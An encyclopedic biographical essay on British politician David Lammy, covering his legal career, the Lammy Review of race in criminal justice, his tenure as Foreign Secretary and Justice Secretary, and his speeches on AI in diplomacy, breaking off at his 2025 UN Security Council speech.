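# David Lammy: career from Tottenham MP to Foreign Secretary and Deputy Prime Minister

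## Law, junior office and the backbenches, 1972–2020

David Lammy is a British Labour politician and lawyer who has been the Member of Parliament (MP) for Tottenham, in north London, since June 2000. He was Foreign Secretary, the cabinet minister in charge of diplomacy and overseas aid, from July 2024 to September 2025. He was then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and removed him. As of December 2026 he is a backbencher, an MP with no post in the government or the opposition's leadership team.

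The title of Deputy Prime Minister carries no legal powers of its own. A Prime Minister can give it to a senior minister or leave it vacant, and the holder mostly stands in for the Prime Minister. On 8 July 2026, for example, Lammy took Prime Minister's Questions because Keir Starmer was at a NATO summit, according to Westminster Brief's *Mr David Lammy*. The deputy does not automatically become the next Prime Minister, and Burnham succeeded Starmer less than two weeks later. Lammy's authority in 2025–26 came from his department. As Justice Secretary and Lord Chancellor, two offices that one minister holds, he ran the courts, prisons and probation service of England and Wales and had a duty to uphold the independence of judges.

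### Training as a lawyer

Lammy grew up in Tottenham, the son of Guyanese parents. At ten he won a choral scholarship to sing at Peterborough Cathedral, and he went to the King's School there, a state school with boarders. He then read law at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London, graduating in 1993, and trained as a barrister, a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court.

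Lammy was probably called to the bar, or formally admitted as a barrister, in February 1995. Wallach (1995), in *Over one hurdle in the race to the Bar*, a newspaper profile dated 22 February of that year, wrote that the call had taken place "last week", and the government's own biography, *The Rt Hon David Lammy MP*, also gives 1995. Most accounts give 1994, including the Law Gazette and Legal Cheek's *Barrister turned Labour MP for Tottenham becomes associate tenant* (2020). Wallach's interview, conducted within days of the event, is better evidence than profiles written decades later.

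Lammy was starting a twelve-month pupillage, the barrister's apprenticeship, when Wallach met him. His London chambers, 3 Serjeants' Inn, did civil work, and he expected to work mainly on medical negligence, with some construction law and other professional negligence. In his free time he helped the Free Representation Unit, a charity that finds advocates for people who cannot pay for one. He told Wallach he was delighted not to have been pushed towards family, crime and immigration, the areas where black barristers usually ended up. He also thought a newcomer had to "understand the system before you can competently take issue with it".

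He finished pupillage in 1996 and took a master's degree in law at Harvard in 1997. He then worked for two law firms, Howard Rice in California until 1998 and D. J. Freeman in London until 2000, when he registered as a non-practising barrister. Doughty Street Chambers, which made him an associate tenant in 2020, described this as practice "as a barrister in England and as an attorney in the United States". The government biography describes his American work more carefully, as that of a barrister qualified in England and Wales who also held an American postgraduate degree. Neither account mentions that he had a tenancy, the permanent place in chambers from which most barristers build a court practice, before 2000. "Barrister" correctly describes his qualification, but his legal career up to then consisted of a year of pupillage and about three years in law firms.

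SOAS's *Rt Hon. David Lammy, MP* describes him as the first black Briton to attend Harvard Law School. Doughty Street Chambers and Legal Cheek repeat the claim, but none of the three gives a source. SOAS employs him as a professor of practice and the chambers were announcing a new colleague, so neither had much reason to check. The government biography mentions his Harvard degree but does not include the claim.

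### The by-election and the junior posts

Lammy first won elected office on 4 May 2000, when he took a seat from Labour's London-wide list on the new London Assembly, a body of 25 members that scrutinises the capital's mayor. He held it for two months. Bernie Grant, the MP for Tottenham and one of the first black Britons in the Commons, had recently died, and later in May Labour chose Lammy to defend Tottenham. He won the by-election on 22 June with 8,785 votes, or 53.5%, and a majority of 5,646 over the Liberal Democrats. Labour's share fell by almost 16 points on a turnout of 34.4%. At 27 he was the youngest MP in the House.

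He has held the seat easily ever since, winning between 57.5% and 81.6% of the vote at every general election from 2010 to 2024, according to UK Parliament's *David Lammy Elections won*.

A secretary of state heads a British government department and normally sits in the cabinet. The junior ministers below are ministers of state and, at the lowest rank, parliamentary under-secretaries of state. Lammy spent nearly eight years in these two junior ranks under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. The dates below come from *David Lammy* on TheyWorkForYou, a public record of MPs' offices and votes.

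| Dates | Rank | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2002 – 13 June 2003 | Parliamentary under-secretary | Health |
| 13 June 2003 – 10 May 2005 | Parliamentary under-secretary | Constitutional Affairs |
| 10 May 2005 – 28 June 2007 | Minister of state | Culture, Media and Sport |
| 29 June 2007 – 5 October 2008 | Parliamentary under-secretary | Innovation, Universities and Skills |
| 5 October 2008 – 5 June 2009 | Minister of state | Innovation, Universities and Skills |
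| 9 June 2009 – 6 May 2010 | Minister of state | Business, Innovation and Skills |

The government biography starts his ministerial service in 2001 and Doughty Street Chambers credit him with nine years of it. Both are too generous.

Lammy was the minister for public health when he voted in 2003 to authorise the invasion of Iraq. Ministers have to vote with the government or resign, so the vote is weaker evidence of his own judgement than a backbencher's would be, though he chose to stay. He then became the most junior minister at the new Department for Constitutional Affairs. Its responsibility for the courts later passed to the Ministry of Justice, which he took charge of in 2025.

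Blair promoted him to minister for culture after the 2005 election. Brown, on becoming Prime Minister in June 2007, demoted him back to the lowest ministerial rank with a brief for skills, then promoted him again fifteen months later to minister for higher education and intellectual property. This last job was bigger than its rank suggests, because his secretary of state, Peter Mandelson, sat in the House of Lords and could not answer questions in the Commons, so Lammy led the department's team there. According to Streetguide, in the summer of 2009 he dealt with London Metropolitan University, overseas students, campus extremism and the job prospects of people graduating into a recession.

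### Out of office by choice

Labour lost the 2010 election, and Lammy kept the higher education brief in opposition until October. In that summer's leadership contest he nominated Diane Abbott, to widen the field, and then supported David Miliband. Miliband's brother Ed won and offered Lammy a post in the shadow cabinet, the opposition's team of senior spokesmen. Lammy turned it down because he wanted to be free to speak on whatever "large cuts in the public services" would bring to Tottenham, which would have been difficult for a spokesman tied to one subject.

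In August 2011 police shot dead a Tottenham man, Mark Duggan. Rioting followed in Tottenham and spread across London and to other English cities. Lammy wrote a book about the causes, *Out of the Ashes*.

In September 2014 he announced that he would seek Labour's nomination for Mayor of London. He came fourth in the party's 2015 ballot with 9.4% of first preferences, behind Sadiq Khan, Tessa Jowell and Abbott. Over two days in August 2015 his campaign used an automated system to ring 35,629 numbers and play a recorded message asking people to back him. The Labour Party had supplied the numbers, but as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2016) explained, recorded automated calls require the recipient's prior consent, which Lammy's team had not obtained.

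In March 2016 the Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, fined Lammy £5,000 over 35,000 nuisance calls urging people to vote, the first such fine for a politician. The fine would fall to £4,000 if he paid promptly (ITV News, *Labour MP David Lammy hit with a £5,000 fine for 35,000 nuisance*, 2016). Graham said canvassers are bound by the same rules as salespeople (Richards, *David Lammy fined £5,000 over 35,000 nuisance calls urging people to vote*, 2016). Lammy apologised "unreservedly" and told The Herald he would have sought the extra permission had he known he needed it.

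### The Lammy Review

In January 2016 David Cameron, the Conservative Prime Minister, asked Lammy to examine how the criminal justice system of England and Wales treats people from black, Asian and other minority ethnic backgrounds. Theresa May kept the project going when she succeeded Cameron. In his covering letter to her, Lammy (2017) wrote that he had seen a chance to build consensus beyond party politics. The sixteen-member advisory panel included both the Labour MP Keir Starmer and the Conservative MP Suella Fernandes, later Home Secretary as Suella Braverman.

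The Lammy Review (2017) rests on more than 300 responses to a call for evidence, on visits to prisons and courts at home and in six other jurisdictions, and on data that the justice system had not usually shown to outsiders. Its main analytical tool, borrowed from the United States, was the relative rate index. Comparing a group's share of prisoners with its share of the population mixes together every decision from arrest onwards. The index isolates one decision at a time. Take the people in a group who reached one stage, work out what fraction went on to the next, and compare that with the fraction for white people:

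relative rate = 100 × (minority fraction going on) ÷ (white fraction going on)

A result of 100 means the two groups had the same rate. Among women arrested in 2014/15, prosecutors charged black women at 88% of the rate for white women. Among those charged, black women went to trial at the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases, at 163% of the rate for white women. A single overall figure would have hidden this reversal between the two steps.

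Overall, though, minorities made up 14% of the population but 25% of prisoners and over 40% of young people in custody. Black people were about 3% of the population and 12% of adult prisoners. Lammy calculated that a prison population matching the country's make-up would have over 9,000 fewer people, and he put the yearly cost of the over-representation at £309 million. Youth justice worried him most. Far fewer young people were offending than a decade earlier, yet the minority share of youth prisoners rose from 25% to 41% between 2006 and 2016.

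Much of the racial disparity arose before cases reached prosecutors. Police arrested black men at more than three times the rate of white men, and the Review's statisticians found that later stages added some disproportion but "rarely at the levels seen in arrest differences". Charging decisions were roughly even across ethnic groups, as were jury verdicts. In more than 390,000 verdicts from 2006 to 2014, juries convicted white, black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity defendants at rates between 66% and 68%. Lammy called juries a success story and credited deliberation, since jurors have to justify themselves to one another. He later sought to restrict the use of juries as Justice Secretary. Verdicts were less even among magistrates, who need no legal qualification and hear about 90% of criminal cases. They convicted 124 minority women for every 100 white women they tried.

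Minority defendants pleaded not guilty to 40% of charges and white defendants to 31%. Lammy attributed the difference to distrust of the system, drawing on the statistics, focus groups and his own conversations with prisoners. The difference matters because an early guilty plea can cut a prison sentence by up to a third, and many schemes that keep offenders out of prison accept only people who admit the offence. A guilty defendant who distrusts the duty solicitor, pleads not guilty and is convicted will therefore serve longer than one who confessed early, even if nobody in the courtroom is prejudiced.

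The most alarming figure came from a Ministry of Justice study of Crown Court sentencing in 2015, which found that the odds of prison for a drug offence were around 240% higher for minority offenders than for white ones, after allowing for age, sex, criminal record and plea. If 30% of white offenders went to prison, odds 240% higher would mean about 59% of minority offenders did, nearly double the risk rather than more than triple. The study could not allow for aggravating and mitigating factors, or for the possibility that minority offenders had committed more serious drug offences. Lammy set out both gaps, called the finding "deeply worrying", and told the judiciary to produce an explanation. Gloucestershire County Council's *Lammy review 2017* quotes simpler relative rates from the Review's analysis paper. These show 141 black men sent to custody for drug offences per 100 white men, and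 227 black women per 100 white women. For all Crown Court offences, the figure for black men was 112. The disparity looks real, but its size depends heavily on the offence and the measure.

#### What he asked for

Lammy made 35 recommendations. The overarching one was "explain or reform", under which an institution that could not give an evidence-based explanation for a disparity would have to act to remove it. He proposed having prosecutors decide on charges without seeing a suspect's name or ethnicity, publishing judges' sentencing remarks, assessing the maturity of offenders up to 21, and setting a target for a representative judiciary by 2025. He also wanted reformed offenders to be able to ask a judge or similar body to seal their criminal records, as many American states allow.

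Lammy proposed deferred prosecution to address the plea problem. He modelled it on Operation Turning Point, a police experiment in the West Midlands from 2011 to 2014. It covered offenders whom the police had already decided to prosecute, who had at most one previous conviction and whom a statistical model rated as low risk. One group was prosecuted as usual, for comparison. The other group signed a contract to complete a programme such as drug treatment, without having to admit guilt. Those who completed it had their cases dropped, and those who did not went to court.

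Overall reoffending was about the same in the two groups, though violent offenders in the deferred group were 35% less likely to reoffend. Victims were more satisfied, and each case cost about £1,000 less. These results were early, and in the body of the Review Lammy made a national roll-out conditional on the final evaluation, but Recommendation 10 omits that condition.

In a short passage in the conclusion, Lammy wrote that he expected the justice system to make more use of algorithms, for example to judge how dangerous a person is. He pointed to American defendants whose sentences rested partly on proprietary software that they could not inspect or challenge, and wrote that England and Wales must avoid this "at all costs". He also wrote that some mathematical models already seemed to disadvantage particular groups. He called for work to begin at once on what accountability should look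 like when such tools inform decisions. He did not make this one of the 35 recommendations or apply these concerns to the risk model used in Turning Point.

#### Objections and results

The civil liberties group Statewatch said in a headline that the Review highlighted discrimination in the criminal justice system but was "a missed opportunity to examine policing". The Review's own figures support this complaint, since the largest differences appear at arrest. But the government had set the terms of reference to start with the Crown Prosecution Service, so Lammy could describe arrest rates and criticise stop and search, but not make policing a subject of the inquiry.

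His claim that black people were more over-represented in prison in England and Wales than in the United States is also open to challenge, because it depends on the measure used. He reported that one in 35 African-American men was behind bars, against one in 214 white men, a ratio of about six to one. His population and prison shares for England and Wales imply a ratio of between four and five to one. The comparison is rough, because the American figures cover only men, but it is enough to cast doubt on the claim.

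"Explain or reform" is a sound principle for deciding where to look, but a riskier one for deciding what to change, because an unexplained gap does not prove discrimination and an institution may reform something that was not the cause. A minority population that is younger than average, for example, will produce more offenders for that reason alone. Lammy knew this argument but had little patience with officials who offered it untested, writing that "speculation is not analysis". He accepted that many causes, including poverty and school exclusion, lie outside the justice system. He concluded that bias persisted in parts of the system, but mostly declined to guess at motives and concentrated on outcomes.

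The government replied in December 2017. The Justice Secretary, David Lidington (2017), in *Criminal Justice System*, thanked Lammy for "thorough and incisive research". On its page for the response, *Lammy Review*, the government promised an account of what it had done or would do about each recommendation. These stated intentions do not show how many of the 35 recommendations it carried out. Doughty Street Chambers wrote in 2020, less specifically, that many of them still guided policy.

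### Windrush and the second referendum

The Review gave Lammy a national platform on race, which he used in 2018 during the Windrush scandal. The Home Office had been treating as illegal immigrants people who had come legally from Commonwealth countries decades earlier, many of them from the Caribbean. In a notice welcoming him as a new colleague, Doughty Street Chambers credits Lammy with leading the campaign for their rights and prompting an official review and a compensation scheme. He was certainly prominent in the campaign, but a welcome notice is a poor guide to how much of this was due to him rather than to the journalists and other campaigners involved.

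Lammy also opposed Brexit and wanted a second referendum, which put him at odds with Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, whom he had helped onto the leadership ballot in 2015. In January 2019, according to Politics.co.uk's *David Lammy*, he warned that Corbyn would get "splinters in places he doesn't want" by sitting on the fence. In March he spoke at a large anti-Brexit rally in Parliament Square alongside Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, and Sadiq Khan. Labour lost the election that December, and Britain left the EU the following month. In 2026 Lammy called for the country to rejoin.

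Lammy also made his fiercest remarks about Donald Trump in these years, as a backbencher with no prospect of having to deal with him. He supported Keir Starmer for the Labour leadership, and on 6 April 2020 the newly elected Starmer appointed him shadow justice secretary.

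## Shadow minister and Foreign Secretary, 2020–2025

Lammy was shadow justice secretary for about twenty months, his first front-bench job since 2010. In June 2020 he opposed a proposal to try some criminal cases without juries to reduce the backlog from the pandemic. He had turned down a post ten years earlier to keep his freedom, and the new job limited it. Although he had campaigned against Brexit for four years, he voted for Boris Johnson's trade deal with the EU on 30 December 2020 because Starmer had decided that Labour would support it.

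Starmer made him shadow Foreign Secretary in November 2021. Lammy visited Kyiv in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said in Grand Continent's *The Lammy Doctrine, A Conversation With The Shadow Foreign Secretary* (2024) that he had made more than 45 trips abroad in the role. He also presented a Sunday radio show on LBC from 2022 until April 2024. His outside income over the 2019–24 parliament was £202,599, the most of any Labour MP.

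### Progressive realism

Lammy wrote more about foreign policy in opposition than most shadow ministers do. He began with *Britain Reconnected* (2023), a pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a Labour-affiliated think tank, that described three trends. First, power had spread to more countries. Britain's economy was almost double the size of China's in 1997, but by 2023 China's was five times the size of Britain's. Second, trade ties, which were supposed to discourage war, were being used for coercion, as when Putin used Russian gas against Ukraine's supporters and the West replied with sanctions. Political scientists call this "weaponised interdependence". Third, foreign and domestic policy had become harder to separate. His example was a couple he knew in Peterborough, who had seen international gangs bring drugs to their streets while the local brickworks declined.

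Lammy proposed to put pragmatism before ideology, judge foreign policy by its effect on working people, and repair relations with allies. His promises included a security pact with the EU, an alliance of countries committed to clean power by 2030, a law against ecocide, and renewed British leadership in overseas development.

Lammy named this approach a year later, in a speech the Fabian Society published as *Progressive realism* (2024). He took two Labour Foreign Secretaries as his models. Ernest Bevin (1945–51) helped to create NATO and wanted a British nuclear bomb, but failed to see the wrongs of empire. Robin Cook (1997–2001) brought human rights and climate change into the Foreign Office's work, but struggled to apply his ideals to defence and to dealings with disagreeable partners. Lammy proposed to "put Bevin at the service of Cook", using Bevin's methods to pursue Cook's aims.

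Lammy set out his foreign policy most fully in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* in April 2024. According to *The UK Braces for a Change of Direction* (Kellner, 2024), he rejected the liberal interventionism of the Blair years, citing Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. He had himself voted for the Iraq war as a minister. He wanted Britain to challenge, compete with and cooperate with China as each case required, and to defend the sovereignty of weaker states, which the West had sometimes undermined. He ruled out rejoining the EU, its single market or its customs union. Kellner noted that Lammy was specific about military cooperation with the EU but said nothing about undoing Brexit's economic damage, and attributed the omission to fear of a Conservative backlash.

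Other readers were harsher. Wright (2024), who had popularised the phrase "progressive realism" years before, warned in *Real Progressive Realism* against being fooled by Lammy's use of it. Roussinos (2024), in *The fatal flaw in David Lammy's Progressive Realism*, thought the two halves were incompatible, writing that "that which is progressive is not realistic". A critic from the American national security world, in Duck of Minerva's *The Contradictions of “Progressive Realism,” and How to Overcome Them* (2024), denied that "realist means" exist, since liberals use the coercive power of the state as readily as realists do. He also pointed out that Lammy promised no more Iraqs while regretting that Barack Obama had not enforced his "red line" over chemical weapons in Syria. He thought it unrealistic to rely on the United States for British security without a plan for Trump's return.

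The most useful criticism was about trade-offs. *Labour's Embrace of Realism*, a commentary in E-International Relations, criticised Lammy for listing institutions such as NATO where he needed plans, and for ignoring what partners like India would want in return for their help. It also expected Britain to "cut its cloth according to American measure" on China. Lammy's formula called for both security and justice, but it gave little help to a minister who could achieve only one. He came closest to ranking his aims when he made European security the first priority, and that ranking decided a good deal of what he did in office.

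### Europe and Ukraine

Lammy became Foreign Secretary on 5 July 2024 and spent his first weekend in Germany, Poland and Sweden. He visited 56 countries and territories in fourteen months. In opposition he had promised to go to Kyiv within 100 days, and he went in September with the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. He had also suggested that a British minister might sometimes attend the EU's Foreign Affairs Council. The suggestion drew negative reactions at the time, but he attended a Council meeting in October 2024.

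Britain and the EU agreed the security pact at a summit in London on 19 May 2025. It was the clearest case of a promise from the 2023 pamphlet becoming policy, though it mainly gave Britain a framework for regular consultation. On 11 June Lammy concluded an agreement with the EU and Spain to remove checks at Gibraltar's land border, and he presented it to the Commons the next day in his statement *Gibraltar* (2025). Britain stayed outside the single market and customs union, as he had said it would.

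Lammy had less control over Ukraine policy, which depended on other governments. His 2024 essay promised British support until Ukraine won, followed by a place in NATO. In March 2025 the Trump administration briefly cut off weapons and intelligence to Ukraine, and once supplies resumed Lammy demanded a "full and unconditional ceasefire" from Putin. On 17 March he told MPs that Britain would consider sending troops to police a settlement, but only with an American "backstop", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the Commons record.

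He was equally careful about Russian state assets that Western governments had frozen. Britain was lending Ukraine £2.26 billion against the profits on these assets and had paid out the first £752 million. Emily Thornberry, the Labour chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Britain held £18 billion of the assets and urged him to get on with seizing them. Lammy refused to act without the rest of the G7. His position was sound because most of the money was in other countries, but it also allowed any reluctant ally to block seizure.

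### The Chagos agreement

On 3 October 2024 Britain agreed to give Mauritius sovereignty over the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, and Starmer signed the treaty on 22 May 2025. Britain would keep Diego Garcia, the island with a joint British-American military base, on a 99-year lease. The Conservatives had opened the negotiations in 2022 and Starmer's envoy, Jonathan Powell, led the last stage, but Lammy was the agreement's main defender in the Commons.

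Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and then removed the inhabitants to make room for the base. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that the separation had been unlawful and that Britain should leave. Lammy argued that a binding judgment might follow and put the base at risk, so Britain should settle while it could still choose the terms.

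Opponents replied that the 2019 opinion was only advisory, that Mauritius was too friendly with China, and that nobody had given the Chagossians a proper say. They also objected to paying rent, which averages £101 million a year in today's prices, or about £10 billion over the lease. The government valued the same payments at £3.4 billion by discounting those far in the future, while opponents quoted the cash total of around £35 billion, which includes a century of inflation.

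Whether the Chagos deal was good value depends mostly on how likely a binding judgment was, and on whether Britain and the United States would have obeyed one. Lammy did not always want to debate it. In the March 2025 debate Priti Patel, the shadow Foreign Secretary, called the deal a "surrender deal" and asked to see a draft treaty before anyone signed it. His reply covered Ukraine, Gaza, Syria, the Houthis and China, but not Chagos. In February he had conceded that the deal would not go ahead if Trump disliked it.

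### Gaza

In November 2023, after an Israeli strike on the Jabalia refugee camp, Lammy called the strike ethically wrong but said such a strike could be lawful if it had a military objective. By the spring of 2024 he was promising a clear change from Conservative policy. He told Grand Continent that Labour would restore money for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, accept the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court (ICC) over the occupied territories, and recognise a Palestinian state without waiting for a final settlement.

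He restored funding to UNRWA within two weeks of taking office, after assurances about the agency's neutrality. On 2 September 2024 he suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licences, covering equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. He exempted F-35 fighter parts supplied to a shared international pool, arguing that the whole fleet depended on them. Campaigners for a full embargo considered these parts the most important of the exports.

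When the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu that November, Lammy said the law left him no discretion and he would have to pass it to the British courts. France said Netanyahu had immunity. As Foreign Secretary, Lammy declined to say whether China's treatment of the Uyghurs was genocide, though he had called it that in opposition. In October 2024 he said that using the word about Gaza "undermines the seriousness of that term". The government's position was that courts should decide whether something is genocide.

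#### The blockade remark

Lammy broke that rule on 17 March 2025. Israel had stopped all food, fuel and medicine entering Gaza on 2 March to force concessions from Hamas. Lammy had landed from Washington at six that morning and had already blamed jet lag for getting Patel's title wrong. In his prepared statement, he called the blockade "appalling and unacceptable", in line with government policy. When the Labour backbencher Rupa Huq then asked him about it, he answered, "This is a breach of international law."

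Later in the debate Jeremy Corbyn pressed him to repeat it, and he did. According to the BBC's *Lammy says Israel international law remarks 'could have been clearer'*, he added that he had suspended arms sales in September largely because of "that breach". This misdescribed his decision, which he had based on a "clear risk" that Israel might use the equipment unlawfully.

Britain's export rules require a minister to assess risk, and a finding of risk allowed Lammy to stop some licences and leave others alone. If the government declared that Israel was actually breaking the law, the remaining exports, including the F-35 parts, would be much harder to defend.

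The next morning Pat McFadden, a senior cabinet minister, told Sky News that Lammy had been speaking for the government. Within hours, Middle East Eye reported, Downing Street had distanced itself from Lammy's remarks. Starmer's spokesman said that Israel was at clear risk of breaching international law, that "the government is not an international court" and that policy had not changed. Asked whether Lammy should apologise, the spokesman referred reporters to the Foreign Office.

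Lammy backed down over the next two days. He told Bloomberg that it was a matter for the courts, and on 20 March he told MPs in his statement *Middle East* (2025) that he "could have been a little clearer". He returned to the "clear risk" wording, but also said it was hard to see how denying aid to civilians could be compatible with international humanitarian law.

The campaign group Caabu, in *Downing Street overrules Foreign Secretary's final recognition* (2025), saw "a clear chasm" between Starmer and Lammy. McFadden's interview suggests confusion as much as a split, since a minister close to Starmer had not known which line to defend. But Lammy made the statement twice, the second time under direct challenge, so a tired slip of the tongue is a weak explanation. He probably believed it, but he could not make it the government's position by saying it at the dispatch box.

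His language hardened as the war went on. On 20 May he told MPs that fewer than ten aid trucks had entered Gaza the previous day, and he suspended talks on a trade agreement with Israel (Westminster Brief, *Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories*, 2025). In July he told a UN conference that Britain would recognise Palestine in September unless Israel met conditions including a ceasefire. On 1 September he reported a UN-backed finding of famine in Gaza City (*Foreign Secretary statement on the Middle East*, 2025).

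### The aid cut

In early February 2025, as the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, the American aid agency, Lammy warned that this could be a "big strategic mistake" and that China and others would fill the gap. He was drawing on Britain's experience: Johnson's government had abolished its separate aid department in 2020, and Lammy thought the country had lost influence as a result.

On 25 February Starmer announced that Britain would cut its aid budget by two-fifths, from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, to help raise defence spending to 2.5%. Anneliese Dodds, the development minister in Lammy's own department, resigned three days later. She wrote that the government could not protect its work in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine with so much less money. Lammy stayed and defended the decision as a hard choice that national security required.

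Washington froze aid programmes almost overnight, while Britain gave about two years' notice of its cut. But Lammy had warned that rivals would move in where the West stopped paying, and that warning applies to a planned cut too. The cut was also hard to reconcile with his promise to restore British leadership in development, and with his praise in *Foreign Affairs* for Cook, whose government had committed Britain to the UN aid target of 0.7%.

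The Prime Minister and the Treasury set the budget, so Lammy could not have prevented the cut alone, but he could have resigned, as Dodds did. His defence of the cut was at least consistent with his priorities, which put European security first. The cut was also the kind of choice that his critics had said the doctrine avoided.

### Trump and Vance

In 2018, as a backbencher, Lammy had called Trump a tyrant and "a woman-hating, neo-Nazi-sympathising sociopath". He began to prepare for Trump's return well before the 2024 election. That May he told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, that he was a "good Christian" and a "small-c conservative" who could find common cause with Republicans. He advised Europeans to "heed the signal, not the noise", by which he meant that they should pay more for their own defence. By then he was describing JD Vance, still a senator, as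 a friend. After Trump won, Lammy dismissed his earlier remarks about him as "old news".

Lammy's friendship with Vance seems to have been real. Both men were Christians from poor families, and Lammy saw Vance at the Vice-President's residence the day before the blockade remark. In August 2025 the Vance family stayed at Chevening, the Foreign Secretary's country house, where the two men went fishing. Lammy had no rod licence and reported himself to the Environment Agency.

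It is difficult to measure what Britain gained from Lammy's decision to stop insulting Trump and seek access to him instead. The Trump administration accepted the Chagos agreement in 2025, and Britain was early to reach a deal on Trump's tariffs, though Starmer also had good relations with Trump and other ministers did much of the trade negotiating. The limits of Lammy's approach are easier to see in the case of Iran. On 20 June 2025 he and his French and German counterparts met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva to urge de-escalation. Two days later American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Asked on 23 June whether the strikes were legal, Lammy declined to comment. His change of approach was sensible for a Foreign Secretary, but it gave him more to lose by disagreeing with Trump in public.

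### Azerbaijan, the Emirates and Sudan

In his Fabian speech, Lammy had said of progressive realism that "cancel culture will not feature", and had promised to work with Britain's Gulf partners rather than snub them. Two disputes showed the drawbacks of working with difficult governments.

In September 2024 Lammy wrote in his online newsletter that Azerbaijan had been able to "liberate" territory it lost in the early 1990s. He meant Nagorno-Karabakh, an ethnic Armenian region that Azerbaijan had retaken by force a year earlier. More than 100,000 Armenians had fled. Brad Sherman, an American congressman, accused Lammy of endorsing ethnic cleansing. Laurence Broers, a scholar of the Caucasus, called the remark poorly informed because Azerbaijan had driven the Armenians out as well as recovering territory. Azerbaijan's ambassador in London said that Lammy was "absolutely true". The Foreign Office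 replied that British policy had not changed, and Armenia asked for further clarification. Lammy's choice of word was more careless than realist, since Britain gained nothing from it.

The dispute over Sudan was more serious. In April 2025 Lammy hosted a London conference on the country's civil war and invited the United Arab Emirates. Sudan's government and many outside critics accused the Emirates of arming the Rapid Support Forces, the militia fighting Sudan's army. The Emirates deny this. Press reports also alleged that Foreign Office officials had discouraged criticism of the Emirates at the UN. Lammy had told MPs in March that the conference was a chance "to get a political process moving", and a process that excluded the outside powers with influence over the fighters would have achieved little. But the participants could not agree a joint communiqué, so Lammy gained little from an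 invitation that had drawn criticism.

### The September reshuffle

On 5 September 2025 Angela Rayner resigned as Deputy Prime Minister after Starmer's ethics adviser found she had broken the ministerial code over underpaid tax on a flat. Starmer gave her title to Lammy, the first person of colour to hold it, and made him Justice Secretary and Lord Chancellor. Yvette Cooper took over the Foreign Office.

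The move was a promotion in rank, and having led the Lammy Review gave Lammy an obvious claim to the justice department. Those who saw it as a removal pointed out that he had lost one of the most senior jobs in government, after years of preparing for it, and received responsibility for crowded prisons and a title without powers. The timing partly supports their view. Lammy had reported the famine in Gaza to MPs only four days earlier, and the decision on Palestine that he had announced at the UN was due within weeks. The Prime Minister probably would not have moved him then if he had thought him indispensable to foreign policy.

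Rayner's departure left Starmer without a deputy prime minister, and he wanted to change several other senior posts on the same day. Lammy was a loyal ally who could fill the vacancy, but he had to give up the Foreign Office. The move was therefore not necessarily a punishment. Cooper was Foreign Secretary when Britain recognised Palestine on 21 September.

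## Artificial intelligence in his diplomacy and in the courts, 2024–2026

Lammy's involvement with artificial intelligence (AI) as Foreign Secretary was mostly giving speeches about it, and as Justice Secretary he led a department that was buying and building it. British AI policy was the responsibility of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Lammy never led. That department also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The Conservatives founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in 2025.

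### AI at the Foreign Office

Lammy's first AI announcement came less than three weeks after he became Foreign Secretary. On 24 July 2024 Britain and India launched the Technology Security Initiative, which The Independent reported as his announcement. The UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024), however, states that the two prime ministers launched the scheme and that their national security advisers run it. An agreement covering seven technologies usually takes longer than three weeks to negotiate, so officials had probably done much of the work before the election.

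AI was one of the seven areas. The two governments planned joint competitions and a conference on detecting bias in algorithms, trade missions, and groundwork for a shared Centre for Responsible AI. They also wanted compatible AI rules. The factsheet contains no budget for these plans. The AI work went to the science department and India's electronics ministry, while Lammy's department received a share of the work on critical minerals.

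In *The Locarno Speech by the Foreign Secretary* (2025), which he gave to his staff and guests on 9 January, Lammy said he planned to bring AI "into the heart of our work". He said a stronger data science team would sit at the centre of the department, and AI would free diplomats from desks in London to serve abroad. He also named AI regulation, along with trade, climate and global health, as a subject on which Britain could cooperate with China.

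He returned to the theme in June in *The Foreign Secretary's Mansion House Speech 2025*, telling a City of London audience that "technology is power" and that it was spreading power among more countries. A month later, in Singapore, he conceded that only the United States and China were big enough to develop all the AI capabilities they needed. At least for AI, this is hard to reconcile with his claim that technology was spreading power.

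As Foreign Secretary, Lammy discussed AI most fully in his Singapore lecture. In *Foreign Secretary Speech*, he asked his audience to imagine an AI unit inside a foreign ministry. It would look for patterns in troop movements, energy flows and online discussion, and model how a crisis in one region might affect others. It would also test the ministry's own plans for weak points and flag dangers that human analysts had missed. He said that such tools already existed, citing American programmes that simulate conflicts and an Estonian centre that detects disinformation. But he said AI would "obviously not solve foreign policy", and that diplomats would still need judgement and the trust of their counterparts.

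Lammy mentioned £290 million for reforming the Foreign Office, without saying how much of it would go on AI. He also wanted friendly countries to align their standards and share tools "within a perimeter of values". He listed the United States, the EU, India and other partners in the Indo-Pacific, but not China. Omitting China did not contradict the Locarno speech, because a government can agree rules with a rival without sharing its tools. However, he had yet to explain what he wanted from Beijing.

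### The Security Council speech

Lammy gave his best-known speech on AI to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, 19 days after he left the Foreign Office. He spoke as Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, but a UK government press release the following month, *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, presents the speech as part of his work as Foreign Secretary. When the Council discussed AI in December 2024, while Lammy was Foreign Secretary, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, spoke for the UK.

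Lammy began *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* by describing the speed of change. He said that everyone with a smartphone, including terrorists, now carried "superhuman expertise". Superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass humans at most kinds of thinking, was, he said, "on the horizon, able to operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf".

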